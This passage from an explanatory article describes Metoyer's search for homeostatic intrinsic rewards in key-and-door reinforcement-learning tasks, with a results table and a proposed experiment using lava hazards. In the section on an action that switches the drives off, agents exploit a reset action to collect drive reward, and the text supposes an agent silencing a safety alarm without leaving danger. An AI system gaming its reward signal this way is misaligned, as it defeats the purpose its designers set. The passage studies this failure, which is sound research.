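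Metoyer searched for a weight, an amount of relief and a refill rate for each need, twelve numbers in all. He tried 120 candidates chosen by a guided method, which concentrates on numbers close to those that have worked well, and 120 chosen at random. Including repeat tests of the finalists, the search took 1,560 training runs on two tasks with keys and doors. He then tested the winners on a task that the search hadn't used, with several closed doors and a key in a side room. The learning score is the average success rate over all of training, and a run counts as solved if the success rate near the end is at least 90%.

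| Reward added to the task reward | Learning score | Runs that solved the new task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.004 | 0 of 20 |
| A novelty bonus | 0.064 | 0 of 20 |
| Winner of the random search | 0.298 | 0 of 20 |
| Winner of the guided search | 0.457 | 4 of 20 |
| Hand-designed drives with task-specific events | 0.768 | 20 of 20 |

The guided search produced a reward that transferred to the new task, but it was far less useful than the hand-designed one, which rewarded exploring, picking up keys and opening the locked door. Metoyer suggests the searched reward for doors ran out at the first door, before the agent reached the locked one, although he didn't test this. On one training task, where the hand-designed reward also used general events, the searched reward did much better, scoring 0.349 to 0.073. The evidence for transfer comes from a single new task.

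### An action that switches the drives off

Metoyer then trained new agents with the winning reward on one of the original tasks, but gave them an extra action that set every need to zero, which they could use at any time without penalty. The learning score fell from 0.829 to 0.136, and the number of runs that solved the task fell from 20 of 20 to 4. Agents with no drives had scored 0.286 on the same task, though in a separate set of runs.

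The limit on reward from the drives helps to explain the collapse. All four drives together can give at most 0.64 in an episode, and a single reset on the first step gives that amount at once. Three of the needs never refill, so pickups, drops and doors earn no reward from the drives for the rest of the episode, and the agent loses the signals that guided it towards the key and the door. Late in training, the agents used the reset on only 7.9% of steps, less than if they had picked actions at random, so constant resetting can't be the whole explanation.

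The search couldn't have selected against this weakness because the reset action didn't exist then. The same problem could affect a drive for safety. If an agent could silence its alarm without leaving the danger, a reward for reducing alarm would give it a reason to stay and silence the alarm.

Metoyer's tasks contained keys, doors and boxes but no hazards, and none of the four events represented injury, so the experiment doesn't test whether a search would find a penalty for danger. The search could have produced an aversion, because the weights could be negative. The winner of the random search penalised dropping things, by at most about 0.003 per drop.

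A homeostatic reward could include injury if getting hurt raised a need and healing lowered it. Suppose a need has a weight of 1 and an injury raises it from 0 to 1, giving the agent a reward of -1. If the injury heals completely 50 steps later, the agent receives a reward of +1, which at a discount factor of 0.99 is worth about 0.6 at the time of the injury. The net loss is about 0.4, compared with 1 for an injury that never heals. This reward would make permanent harm worse than temporary harm without a separate rule for traps.

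### An experiment with hazards

To test whether search produces a danger term, researchers would need environments with something deadly, such as lava. Death would have to end the agent's whole lifetime, because an agent that restarts loses little by dying. The lava should look the same in every environment, so that one danger term can apply in all of them, but its position should vary, so that each agent still has to learn. The risk would also have to be large enough that avoiding lava raises average fitness, which was not the case for the deadly version of object A.

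With the same number of training runs for each, the researchers could search over three kinds of inheritance:

- rewards for the task and for novelty, without any danger signal;
- the same rewards plus a warning signal near lava, with a weight that could be positive, negative or zero;
- the task reward alone, with inherited beliefs about what lava does.

If the agents with the warning signal had the highest fitness in new environments, this would support an innate danger term. If the agents with inherited beliefs did just as well, one ordinary reward with the right prior would be enough.

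The researchers should repeat the search with harmless lava, because the dark room and the fish show that a search can penalise things that do no harm. A negative weight on the warning signal would count as fear only if it largely disappeared when the lava was harmless. They should also vary how well the agents plan, as Sorg and colleagues did with the bird. If the conjecture about unlimited agents is right, the warning signal should help less as the agents' planning and beliefs improve.
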